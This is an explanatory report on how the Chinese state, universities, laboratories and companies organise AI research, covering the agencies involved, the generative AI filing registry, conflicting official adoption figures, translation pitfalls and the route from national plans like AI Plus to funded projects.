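# State, Companies and Universities in Chinese AI Research, and China's Place in Global AI Competition

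## The organisations that do AI research in China

Private companies, universities, state-backed laboratories and state-owned enterprises all do artificial intelligence (AI) research in China. The one-party state sets national priorities, supplies part of the money and infrastructure, and controls which AI services may reach the public. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers policy up to May 2026, describes China and the United States as the two most influential centres of AI development.

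### Basic concepts

Work on AI falls into research, model development and deployment. Research produces new methods and findings, mostly reported in papers. In model development, engineers gather data, choose a design and train a particular system on large numbers of chips, often for weeks. Deployment puts the trained model to use, for example as a public chatbot or inside a hospital's software.

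In China, the people who make a discovery and the people who could sell it often have different employers. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that state-run universities and institutes account for a much greater share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in competitors such as the United States. Murphy was writing about science in general, and language models may be an exception, since companies train most of the well-known Chinese ones.

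Chinese law also treats research and public release differently. Since 2023, developers have had to get a chatbot through an official review before offering it to the public. In *Artificial Intelligence*, MERICS, a German institute for research on China, calls this a de facto licensing regime. The rules do not cover models that a university or company uses only for its own research.

Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write, answer questions and produce computer code. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category within months as more capable models are released.

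An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Many people use "open source" for both weights and software, but MERICS considers "open weight" more accurate for these models, whose developers usually don't publish the training data. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the sharing platform Hugging Face since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. The count leaves out American companies that keep their large models closed. It is good evidence that many Chinese developers can train models at that scale, but it doesn't show whose models are best.

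Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Chinese policy documents often use the term "intelligent compute", which typically means computing power designed specifically for AI, according to CSET's translation of *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers send the stronger model many prompts and train their own model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's is disputed. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the Chinese companies accused of large-scale distillation. Jernite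 and colleagues doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese models' performance, because figures from the American companies making the accusations show only minimal access by the accused developers. Their argument depends on how many outputs a developer would need to make a real difference.

### A short chronology

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that aimed to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones. The first wave of Chinese language models followed in 2023. The search company Baidu announced its chatbot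 ERNIE Bot in March, and by August regulators had cleared it and ten other models for release. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that MERICS rates as a rival to OpenAI's o1, particularly at reasoning tasks; the share price of the American chip designer Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day. In August 2025 the State Council published AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and research. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the main statement of national priorities for 2026 to 2030, at its session of 5–12 March 2026 (Janes). The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

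### Party and government

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government are formally separate, but the Party holds political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state organisations. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 map of the AI bureaucracy, gives this account and warns that parts of the map are informed speculation. The top leaders give direction through Party commissions that rank above the ministries. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans, including those of 2017 and 2025. The ministries and agencies below it write almost all the regulations.

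The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's planning commission. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes it as arguably the most powerful ministry-level department under the State Council. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how effective it is. The NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, which is the visible sign of its coordinating role. It also leads implementation of AI Plus.

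The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding rules on AI, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. It also runs the compulsory registration and testing of models. Its original concern was political content, but more recently the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address AI-enabled cyber attacks, psychological harm and loss of human control over AI. The CAC is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chaired until he handed over to Cai Qi in 2023, according to the Asia Society.

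The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans science policy, advises the leadership and funds major national projects. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with AI in industry, and its institutes set standards and test and certify products. Xin Guobin, a vice minister, told reporters in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

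The agencies' roles change over time. Uber, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, using information up to the end of 2020, named MOST and MIIT as the two ministries in charge of AI development. Singer and Sheehan describe the CAC as dominant from 2020 to late 2022, with the NDRC gaining influence after that. The agencies also often act jointly, and the order of signatures on a document roughly indicates which had more influence. The CAC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI first and the NDRC second. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* lists MIIT as the first author, ahead of the CAC and the NDRC.

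Provincial and city governments carry out national plans and add their own goals. After 2017 they launched AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, competing with one another for companies and researchers. Jernite and colleagues explain that local governments must draw up working arrangements in line with the Five-Year Plan, and that local regulations that contradict national ones have no force. Within those limits, a province can set its own targets. Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

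### Laboratories, academies and universities

The fifteenth Five-Year Plan (translated into English by Euclera) lists national laboratories, national research institutions, high-level research universities and leading technology companies as China's "national strategic science and technology forces". The national laboratories are to lead major state research tasks, while the universities are to be the main force in basic research and to train researchers. A separate chapter gives companies the "principal role" in deciding on, investing in and organising technological innovation. These roles are aims as much as descriptions. The previous plan had only a single line on the companies' role, and Murphy, in the DigiChina forum, reads its expansion into a chapter as the government's tacit admission that the gap between research and industry has been getting worse.

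The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the largest of the national research institutions. It answers directly to the State Council and runs about a hundred institutes across the sciences. Its Institute of Automation in Beijing works on machine learning and has built Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound.

A state-backed laboratory is a research institute that central or local government founded and largely funds, often in partnership with universities and companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory works on advanced models and, increasingly, on AI governance. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen builds large computing platforms and takes part in military-civil fusion, China's policy of having civilian companies and universities contribute to military technology. High Capacity, researcher Kyle Chan's newsletter, says that laboratories formed by local governments have played a key role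 in foundational research, industry standards and talent development.

Analysts disagree about how much these laboratories matter. MERICS sees state-backed laboratories as frontrunners in China, in contrast to the United States, where large technology companies drive AI development. RAND's *Full Stack* (Chan et al., 2025) attributes most of the recent growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies. The two assessments may use different measures, since a laboratory can be prominent in research and standards while companies make the models that people use.

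Universities train the researchers that the other organisations hire, and the leading universities are public. Some also produce companies. The Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing built the ChatGLM language models and founded Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

### Companies

A state-owned enterprise is a company that the central or a local government controls, such as the telecoms operator China Mobile. Supervisory commissions known as SASACs manage the government's shares and influence the companies as a shareholder would. Jernite and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include companies in which the state holds even a minority stake, so figures for "state-owned" activity in AI depend heavily on the definition used. In AI, these enterprises act largely as investors, builders of computing centres and customers. Many hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025,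 as they had rushed to buy AI applications after the 2017 plan. The state is still creating national companies for the field. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) reports the inauguration on 20 October 2026 of China National Data Group, which has a mandate to develop data resources and support AI.

The large technology companies have enough money, users and cloud-computing capacity to do research and to develop and deploy models in-house. Alibaba, an online retailer and the biggest seller of AI cloud services, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, the most popular in China with 168 million monthly users, according to MERICS. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei also train models, and Huawei designs AI chips.

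AI start-ups concentrate on the models themselves. The best known are DeepSeek, which came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The start-ups are only partly independent of the large companies. By March 2024, Alibaba had invested in MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, as well as in two of their competitors. The term "start-up" is also becoming less accurate, since Zhipu and MiniMax have both listed on the stock market.

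### Three descriptions of the system

Observers describe the whole arrangement in three rival ways:

- a centrally directed effort, in which the Party sets the goals and laboratories and companies carry them out;
- a private contest, in which companies compete for users, staff and investors and the state follows behind;
- a stage built by the state, on which companies compete.

Those who see Chinese AI research as centrally directed point to the Party's growing control over science. IGCC (2025), a research institute of the University of California, treats the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 as an increase in authoritarian command, and the Jamestown Foundation (2025) groups state institutions, elite laboratories and firms under a "new national system". Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, object that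 the top-down view understates companies' agency. DeepSeek also fits that view poorly, since it developed inside a hedge fund and R1 seems to have surprised China's leaders as much as anyone.

History supports the view that competition between private companies has driven Chinese AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. But those companies grew in a home market that regulation and censorship shielded from their main Western competitors, so their growth also owed a good deal to the state.

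The remaining description, in which the state sets the conditions for companies' work, fits the government's own account. In 2017 the State Council adopted a "market-dominant" principle under which companies would choose the technical route while officials handled planning, policy support and regulation. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, draw a similar picture from interviews with experts, with government at the centre and regional clusters competing for talent and capital, though much of their evidence predates large language models. But the description could fit almost any arrangement, because it does not specify how far the state also chooses the companies. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, list several ways the state steers private firms, including minority shareholdings, a Party presence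 inside companies and the official designation of champions.

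## What public sources in Chinese and English can show

Researchers outside China who study how far the state directs AI work rely mostly on documents published for other purposes. For example, a ministry issues a plan to instruct local officials, and a company writes a prospectus to sell shares. Few of these researchers can visit the laboratories or question the officials, so they check where the documents agree or conflict.

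### The main types of source

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy texts | Official goals and targets, and the agencies that signed | Whether anyone carried the policy out |
| Regulators' filings | Who offers AI services to the public, and where | Internal and military systems; later versions of a model |
| Company registration records | Shareholders, managers, registered capital | Control through contracts or offshore companies |
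| Procurement notices | What a public body wanted to buy, often with price and supplier | Secret purchases; whether the product worked |
| Stock-market prospectuses | Revenue, research spending, main customers | Companies that have not applied to list |
| Paper authorship and funding acknowledgements | Who works with whom, and which programmes paid | Unpublished research; the size of the grants |
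| Model cards and code repositories | A model's size, licence and test scores | Training data, full costs, most closed models |
| Chinese media | Officials' exact words; local projects | Failures and disputes that editors avoid |
| Leaked or anonymous reporting | Decisions that nobody announced | Evidence that readers can check; the informant's motives |

Policy texts are the easiest of these sources to find and to read too much into. The 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, *“人工智能+制造”专项行动实施意见*, sets targets for 2027 that include 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark companies. The plan is good evidence of what eight agencies agreed to promote. But officials can meet the last target by giving 1,000 companies the title, so a later announcement of success would prove little about what happens in factories.

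Records that companies must file by law are harder to embellish, though each covers a narrow subject. The company register names shareholders, so a researcher can trace a city government's stake in a start-up. A stake doesn't necessarily bring control, however, and many Chinese technology groups hold their businesses through offshore companies and contracts that don't appear in the register. A prospectus provides stronger evidence, because auditors check the accounts and the company risks penalties for false statements. Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish their accounts when they listed, but a developer that stays private doesn't have to. Procurement notices record orders or planned orders, and researchers who use them to study the armed forces can rarely tell whether a system entered service.

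Public sources tend to give exact research funding figures only for small sums. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an annotated guide to the literature, cites a National Natural Science Foundation call for six projects of 500,000 yuan each, with AI safety among the topics. The state also runs a "mega-project" on next-generation AI. The guide gives an estimate of about 50 billion yuan for each of the country's 16 mega-projects, but the government publishes no totals. A paper's acknowledgements can therefore show that the mega-project supported the work, but not how much it paid.

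Counts of papers depend on which publications the researcher includes. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences, published from 2000 to 2024. Conferences are a suitable source because they carry much of the best AI research, but this sample leaves out journals and the technical reports that companies post online, where many developers of language models describe their work.

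Outsiders can check only some of the claims in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and rerun the tests, but people outside the company can't verify the cost of training or the origin of the data. Reporting based on anonymous sources is even harder to check, but it can cover unannounced arrangements, such as the NDRC's coordination of AI policy.

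### A worked example: the generative AI registry

Chinese regulators publish lists of the generative AI services that developers file before launch. This registry is probably the nearest thing to a census of Chinese AI products. *China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, analyses more than 6,000 of its records, updated to November 2025, to test the common picture of a government-backed race towards artificial general intelligence.

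The study uses two datasets. One, which Qian labels AIGC for "AI-generated content", covers public-facing models. It counts organisations as developers if they trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned an open one, and as deployers if they put somebody else's model into a service unchanged. The other, DSA, covers "deep synthesis algorithms", the individual functions that generate text, images, audio or video. Qian used it only for the major developers, to see what they build their models to do. Qian left out a further official list, which covers recommendation algorithms and other non-generative systems.

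Private companies, including Alibaba, the education company TAL and a few foreign firms such as Tesla, have dominated both development and deployment since 2023. Among state-owned enterprises, China Telecom filed five models, China Mobile three and the computer maker Inspur seven. Public hospitals deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks deployed seven customer-service assistants.

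A count of filings is strong evidence of who offers AI to the public, but weaker evidence of who funds or directs the work, because it leaves out subsidies, shareholdings and the use of state computing centres. The line between state and private is also loose. Qian discusses the carmaker Great Wall Motors among the state-affiliated deployers, although the state holds only about 8% of it.

Each registry entry covers a family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, as do all the versions of Qwen that Alibaba released in 2025. Regulators intended the deep synthesis filings to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. Qian accepts that the count greatly understates real development activity. The problem also weakens another of the study's conclusions, that most leading developers are pursuing commercial products rather than racing at the frontier. A company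 can get five entries for five shopping assistants but only one for five increasingly strong versions of the same model, so the registry would look commercial even if developers were competing fiercely at the frontier.

Regulators built the filing system to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability inside China. It doesn't cover companies' internal systems, unreleased research, military work or overseas operations. These gaps probably inflate the private share by an unknown amount, since consumer companies have to file and military institutes don't.

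The list dates also need adjusting, because a model usually takes two to five months to get from filing to the public list, so entries run roughly three months late. Without that adjustment, an analyst would date the reaction to DeepSeek's January 2025 release of R1 too late. Deployments jumped about three months after the release, and newly developed models about six months after it.

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80% of all development and deployment, and the top three for over 60%. Researchers and companies cluster there, but dozens of cities in these regions also pay developers a one-off reward for each filing, so some entries may reflect where a company found it profitable to file. Local governments cite the totals as a sign of strength. China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) gives 139 large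 models for the city as of 24 December 2025. The national total in China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) counts models "released", a different unit, so dividing one number by the other would not give Shanghai's share. Qian published both datasets for others to correct and warned that they are imperfectly cleaned and may miss some records.

### Two official adoption rates

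On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited NDRC data that put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in China's key industries above 80%. Two days later, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (闫, 2026) cited a figure from MIIT, the industry ministry, of above 30% among major manufacturing enterprises. At first sight, the two figures conflict on whether most of Chinese industry uses AI.

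The NDRC's 80% figure is older than the December article. *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026) includes it in a report on a 7 July press conference, where Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-technology department, presented the commission's latest AI figures. Neither account defines penetration, lists the key industries or explains who collected the data. Xinhua placed the figure beside a remark by Wang that also appears in *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (央视新闻, 2026), the state broadcaster's account of a briefing on 3 November. That account gives a count of more than 56,000 smart factories but doesn't include the 80% figure, though the broadcaster may have left it out. Either way, the December article presented a figure that was nearly five months old as current.

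MIIT's figure is clearer, at least in Chinese. On 20 July Wang Weiming, the ministry's chief engineer, gave it as the share of 规模以上制造业企业 (manufacturers "above designated size") that use AI technology, according to *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026), a report by the business news service Yicai (第一财经). The category covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, so many of these "major" enterprises are quite small. The figure counts companies, so one that uses AI in a single workshop may count the same as one that uses it everywhere.

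Sources differ on which companies this figure covers. Two weeks earlier, another MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, gave the same "over 30%" for industrial companies, a wider group that includes mines and utilities (第一财经, *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%*, 2026). Caixin (2026) had reported it for large manufacturers in March. Because the figure stayed at "over 30%" from March to December, it can't show how fast adoption is growing.

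The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, an institute under MIIT, found that AI had reached 34.2% of "key scenarios" in manufacturing in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before (马 and 汪, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). A scenario is a task such as product design, so this rate is not the share of companies using AI. The institute also found that 10.6% of manufacturers above the size threshold used large models. *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (经济日报, 2026), from the state newspaper Economic Daily, reports the three measures together, and they suggest that only about a third of the manufacturers that use AI use large models. The rest presumably rely on older techniques, such as software that inspects parts for defects.

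Much of this information probably comes from the companies themselves. In *关于开展全省规模以上工业企业两化融合及数字化转型重点指标评估工作的通知* (2022), Jiangsu province's industry department asked firms to assess their own digitalisation on the institute's online platform, which compiles national results every October. The AI rates likely come from the same exercise, though this is unconfirmed. If so, they depend on how generously managers grade their factories. Managers might be generous because officials consult the ratings from Jiangsu's AI self-test, *江苏省制造业领域人工智能技术场景应用自评测参考* (2026), when they select smart factories for recognition. The test's entry level can also be low; for one design task, it starts with introducing design-assistance software.

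Both headline figures could still be true. The NDRC's key industries may include banking and telecoms, where adoption is easier, or the commission may treat an industry as penetrated once some of its companies use AI. Counting ordinary digital tools as AI would also push the figure above 80%, since China Daily (2026) reports that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made some digital upgrade by December 2025. According to China Innovation Watch (2026), the NDRC has also cited data from the market research firm IDC in which industrial AI penetration rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year. Part of that rise probably comes from a change in what IDC counted.

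In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, the Chinese specialists Zhu, Geng and He (2026) see an "urgent need" to settle what AI industry statistics should cover. At its November briefing, the NDRC promised a classification guide for AI application scenarios, according to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). Until the commission explains its 80% figure, MIIT's data are the better guide to manufacturing.

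### What reading both languages adds

Part of the confusion over adoption comes from translation. The NDRC's term in July was 渗透率, "penetration rate", while MIIT used 普及率, which is closer to "prevalence" or "adoption rate". Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) also translates MIIT's term as "penetration rate", so in English the two figures seem to measure the same thing and disagree. It also translates manufacturers above designated size as "major large and medium-sized enterprises", which omits manufacturing and changes the size of company covered. Someone reading only the English could not recover either detail.

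Wagner and colleagues warn that official English versions of government documents also sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways, citing a 2022 study by Mokry of foreign-policy statements. They add that machine translation helps but can't show why an official chose one word over another with a different place in Party ideology. Independent translators disagree too. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the AI Plus target for 2027 as a "usage rate" above 70% for new devices and AI agents, and explains this as 70% of people. MERICS writes 70% "penetration". The wording matters because officials could meet a target for people, companies or devices at very different times.

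Some terms have no settled English equivalent:

- 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". In the manufacturing plan it describes a dependable supply of core AI technologies and also the governance of AI risks. A count of documents that mention "AI safety" can therefore pick up supply chains and censorship along with the danger of losing control over AI.
- 备案 means putting something on file with an authority, though for chatbots the procedure involves an official review. STCSM, Shanghai's science and technology commission, uses it for 137 models that had "passed" filing, where China Daily's English has "registration". Regulators use another word, 登记, for the lighter registration of applications that call on a model already on file, and "registration" in English may mean either.
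- 两化融合, literally "the fusion of the two -isations", refers to combining information technology with industry. The national score of 67.1 that 汪 and 马 (2026), in *数智跃升 中国制造业两化融合发展水平达67.1*, report is a composite index, up from 59.6 in 2022. It is easy to mistake for a percentage of factories.

Names and dates cause smaller errors. CSET lists one signatory of the manufacturing plan as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the Party name of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so a search for the government name could miss the document. The agencies drew up the text on 25 December 2025 and MIIT posted it on 7 January 2026, so citations may give either year.

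Research published only in Chinese is harder to find. Li and colleagues' dataset covers conferences that publish in English, so it would miss an article in a Chinese engineering journal, even one that many Chinese engineers read. In 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, suspended many overseas institutions' access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Web pages also disappear. Wagner and colleagues supply archived copies for several of their Chinese links and mark one article that they failed to archive. Readers who plan to cite a Chinese page can guard against losing it by saving it the day they read it.

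### Rules for weighing a claim

- Trace the claim to its earliest statement in the original language, and date it from there. Ten articles that repeat one official's remark are one piece of evidence.
- Before comparing two percentages, write down what each is a percentage of. If nobody can supply that for a figure, leave it out of the comparison, even if it is official.
- Ask who gains. A self-rating that helps a factory win an award deserves less weight than a loss that a company admits in its prospectus.
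- Treat absence as evidence only where the source would have recorded the thing. A missing registry entry may suggest that a company has no public chatbot, but it says nothing about the army.
- Match the verb to the source. A plan supports "intends to", a procurement notice "tried to buy" and a filing "offers". To write "works", find a test by somebody other than the seller.
- Use an anonymous report as a lead, and give it more weight once a document or a person with separate access confirms it.
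- Replace "China" with the name of the ministry, city or company wherever possible. If no name fits, the claim is probably too broad for its evidence.

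## How government priorities become research programmes

In China, a national priority usually reaches laboratories and companies through a series of documents. Party leaders endorse a goal, and the State Council and the Five-Year Plan set out what it covers. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans, and agencies invite organisations to apply for projects. AI Plus has gone through all these steps since 2024, though not always in that order.

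### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The government first listed AI among its key national tasks in 2015 and put it in a Five-Year Plan in 2016, according to a 2026 policy review by the rating agency Dagong. The State Council's 2017 plan then called for China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It also set a target for the industry's size at each date, rising to 1 trillion yuan for core AI businesses in 2030. Officials already put the core industry above 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, although they may now count more businesses as AI.

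AI Plus continues the 2017 strategy, as the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out, but puts more weight on using AI. Leaders announced it in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council turned it into a programme covering six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The programme aims for more than 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2030. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes this as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, which would be a much bigger change. In CSET's translation, most of the State Council text consists of instructions to "support", "encourage" or "accelerate" something, with no number or deadline. The State Council leaves coordination to the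 NDRC and tells regions and ministries to adapt the programme to local conditions.

A Five-Year Plan starts with recommendations from the Party's Central Committee. The government drafts an outline from them, and the National People's Congress approves it. For the fifteenth plan, this process ran from October 2025 to March 2026, so AI Plus was already under way when the plan endorsed it. EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, lists the same six fields in the same order in a box on AI Plus.

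Analysts disagree about how strongly the plan backs AI. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, called AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote of an "all-in embrace" in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. But the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. The plan's wording supports both views, because it commits much more firmly to deployment than to the most expensive research. The government will "fully implement" AI Plus, but it will only study the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters and "explore" routes to general AI.

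### From a national text to a call for projects

The later steps are clearest in the energy industry. In 2025, energy officials issued opinions on AI in their sector that cite the State Council text as their basis, according to CSET's translation. The National Energy Administration then asked organisations in the sector to propose valuable uses of AI, and an expert panel narrowed the proposals to 51. In a notice dated 14 May 2026, the administration published the list, which includes software to draft and assess plans for the power grid, and invited applications for pilot projects.

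An energy company with one of the 51 problems had to be willing to open its operations to outsiders. It could then choose its own AI suppliers, form a consortium with them and write a proposal. Each provincial energy authority and the headquarters of each central state-owned energy group could rank and forward up to ten proposals by 30 July. Officials therefore controlled the final list and the number of places, while companies suggested the problems and picked their partners. The notice mentions no grant, so the main attraction for an AI developer is probably access to a working grid or mine and its data.

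Cities also offer money. *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), a set of measures from Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会), cites the national opinions on AI in manufacturing and offers up to 20 million yuan for work on industrial models, coding models and agents. In a call for AI Plus projects, the commission required applicants to be legal entities in Shanghai and normally allowed one project each. Projects had to finish by the end of 2027, and those with other city funding were generally ineligible. A company elsewhere would need a Shanghai subsidiary to apply, so the city can pursue a national goal while building up its own industry.

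State-owned enterprises get more direct instructions. Their central supervisor, SASAC, has published about 100 benchmark uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. In one, the steelmaker China Baowu uses an AI controller to run a furnace from mixing the materials to removing the slag. A SASAC official put the gain at tens of millions of yuan a year, a modest sum for the world's largest steel producer.

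### Pilot bases and the software plan

The State Council text also ordered the construction of national AI application pilot bases. In Chinese industry, a pilot test (中试) comes between a laboratory prototype and full production. A pilot base gives companies shared computing power, data and test sites, so they don't each have to build their own. At the base for industrial software in Jinan, AI programs are tried out in a simulated workshop before they are used in a factory, according to GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026). Inspur signed agreements with more than 20 software companies and manufacturers at the launch, according to a Jiemian report (2026) based on Inspur's own account.

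By November 2026, national bases covered manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy, as well as narrower fields such as metallurgy and petrochemicals. Hangzhou's base for culture and tourism occupies 142,000 square metres, and when it opened in September, 24 companies had registered and 18 had moved in, according to the city's news site, 杭州网 (2026). Its three-year targets include 33 pioneering uses and 15 industry standards. Chongqing opened a base for human resources services on 21 November. Xinhua reported that the base had finished five of its 27 planned datasets.

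At its briefing on 3 November, the NDRC promised more work on the bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Ten days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the commission also plans problem-solving drives, starting with dangerous work such as mining and disaster rescue. CCTV said the overall aim was to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, a phrase the Party's annual economic conference had used in December 2025, as quoted in 环球网's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026). Officials evidently follow the leaders' language closely, though repeating a phrase takes a ministry almost no effort.

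The "AI Plus Software" plan applies the programme to software companies. MIIT issued it on 11 September 2026, according to 每日经济新闻 (2026), a business newspaper. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) dates it to 20 October, the day after a State Council meeting on AI Plus, when state media covered the plan again. By 2028, MIIT wants:

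- 20,000 software companies above the official size threshold to be using AI coding tools and development platforms;
- 100 projects to upgrade software companies with AI;
- 100 benchmark applications of AI agents in key industries;
- at least five high-quality open-source projects.

These targets measure adoption and output, and none of them requires a scientific advance. The plan also calls for research on making agents reliable in complex tasks, but it sets no numerical target for this. At the press conference, a vice president of a research institute under MIIT explained the plan's section on agents and said the institute would support the plan with testing, evaluation and other services. The institute will therefore help both promote and assess agent software.

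### Programmes for research

AI Plus mostly supports applications. Scientists who want to develop new methods usually apply to other programmes, which differ mainly in who chooses the problem.

- The National Natural Science Foundation funds basic research. For its ordinary grants, scientists propose their own topics and other scientists review them. It also issues calls on set themes.
- National key research programmes work from guidelines. The science ministry lists topics and expected results, and teams from universities, institutes and companies compete to take them on.
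- In an open call (揭榜挂帅, roughly "take down the notice and take command"), an agency publishes a specific problem and any qualified team may bid to solve it. The aim is to judge teams on results more than on seniority. MIIT started using such calls for AI in 2018. The energy pilots differ because an energy company must normally lead the bid.
- Major projects concentrate money on a few national goals for many years. The state's "mega-project" on next-generation AI belongs here.

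From 2021 to 2025, the key research programmes supported people more than 700,000 times and the foundation did so more than 500,000 times, according to the Beijing News (新京报, 2026). Both figures cover all the sciences and count a person once for each project, so they don't show how many people received support for AI.

On 29 September 2026, the science minister, Yin Hejun, announced a new set of major national tasks. According to Science and Technology Daily, the frontier technologies include AI, quantum technology and biomanufacturing, and basic research includes "intelligent scientist systems", meaning AI that does scientific research. Yin named fields, and the projects will come later. The ministry will continue existing major projects, prepare new ones aimed at 2035 and launch key research programmes for the new plan period, according to Yicai (第一财经). China News Service reported that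 the ministry wants provinces to take on more of the national tasks and expects government money to draw in spending by companies and local governments.

The ministry also wants research to begin where there is demand. Vice minister Zhang Guangjun called for this change and criticised the habit of producing a result first and looking for a use afterwards, Xinhua reported. Starting from demand may help with industrial problems, but it suits basic research less well because discoveries are hard to specify in advance. At the same briefing, another vice minister promised more central funding for basic research and support for neglected disciplines.

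Ben Murphy notes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan offers leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending in state-funded projects. The plan also promises companies more data from these projects, but Murphy points out that it doesn't specify who will choose the companies.

### The national AI team

The science ministry had already tried choosing companies by name. In November 2017 it assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It later added SenseTime for computer vision and, in 2019, ten more companies, including Huawei and Xiaomi. The press called them the "national AI team". Each company was to build an open platform in its field that other developers could use. Being chosen brought a company prestige and official contacts, but not a monopoly.

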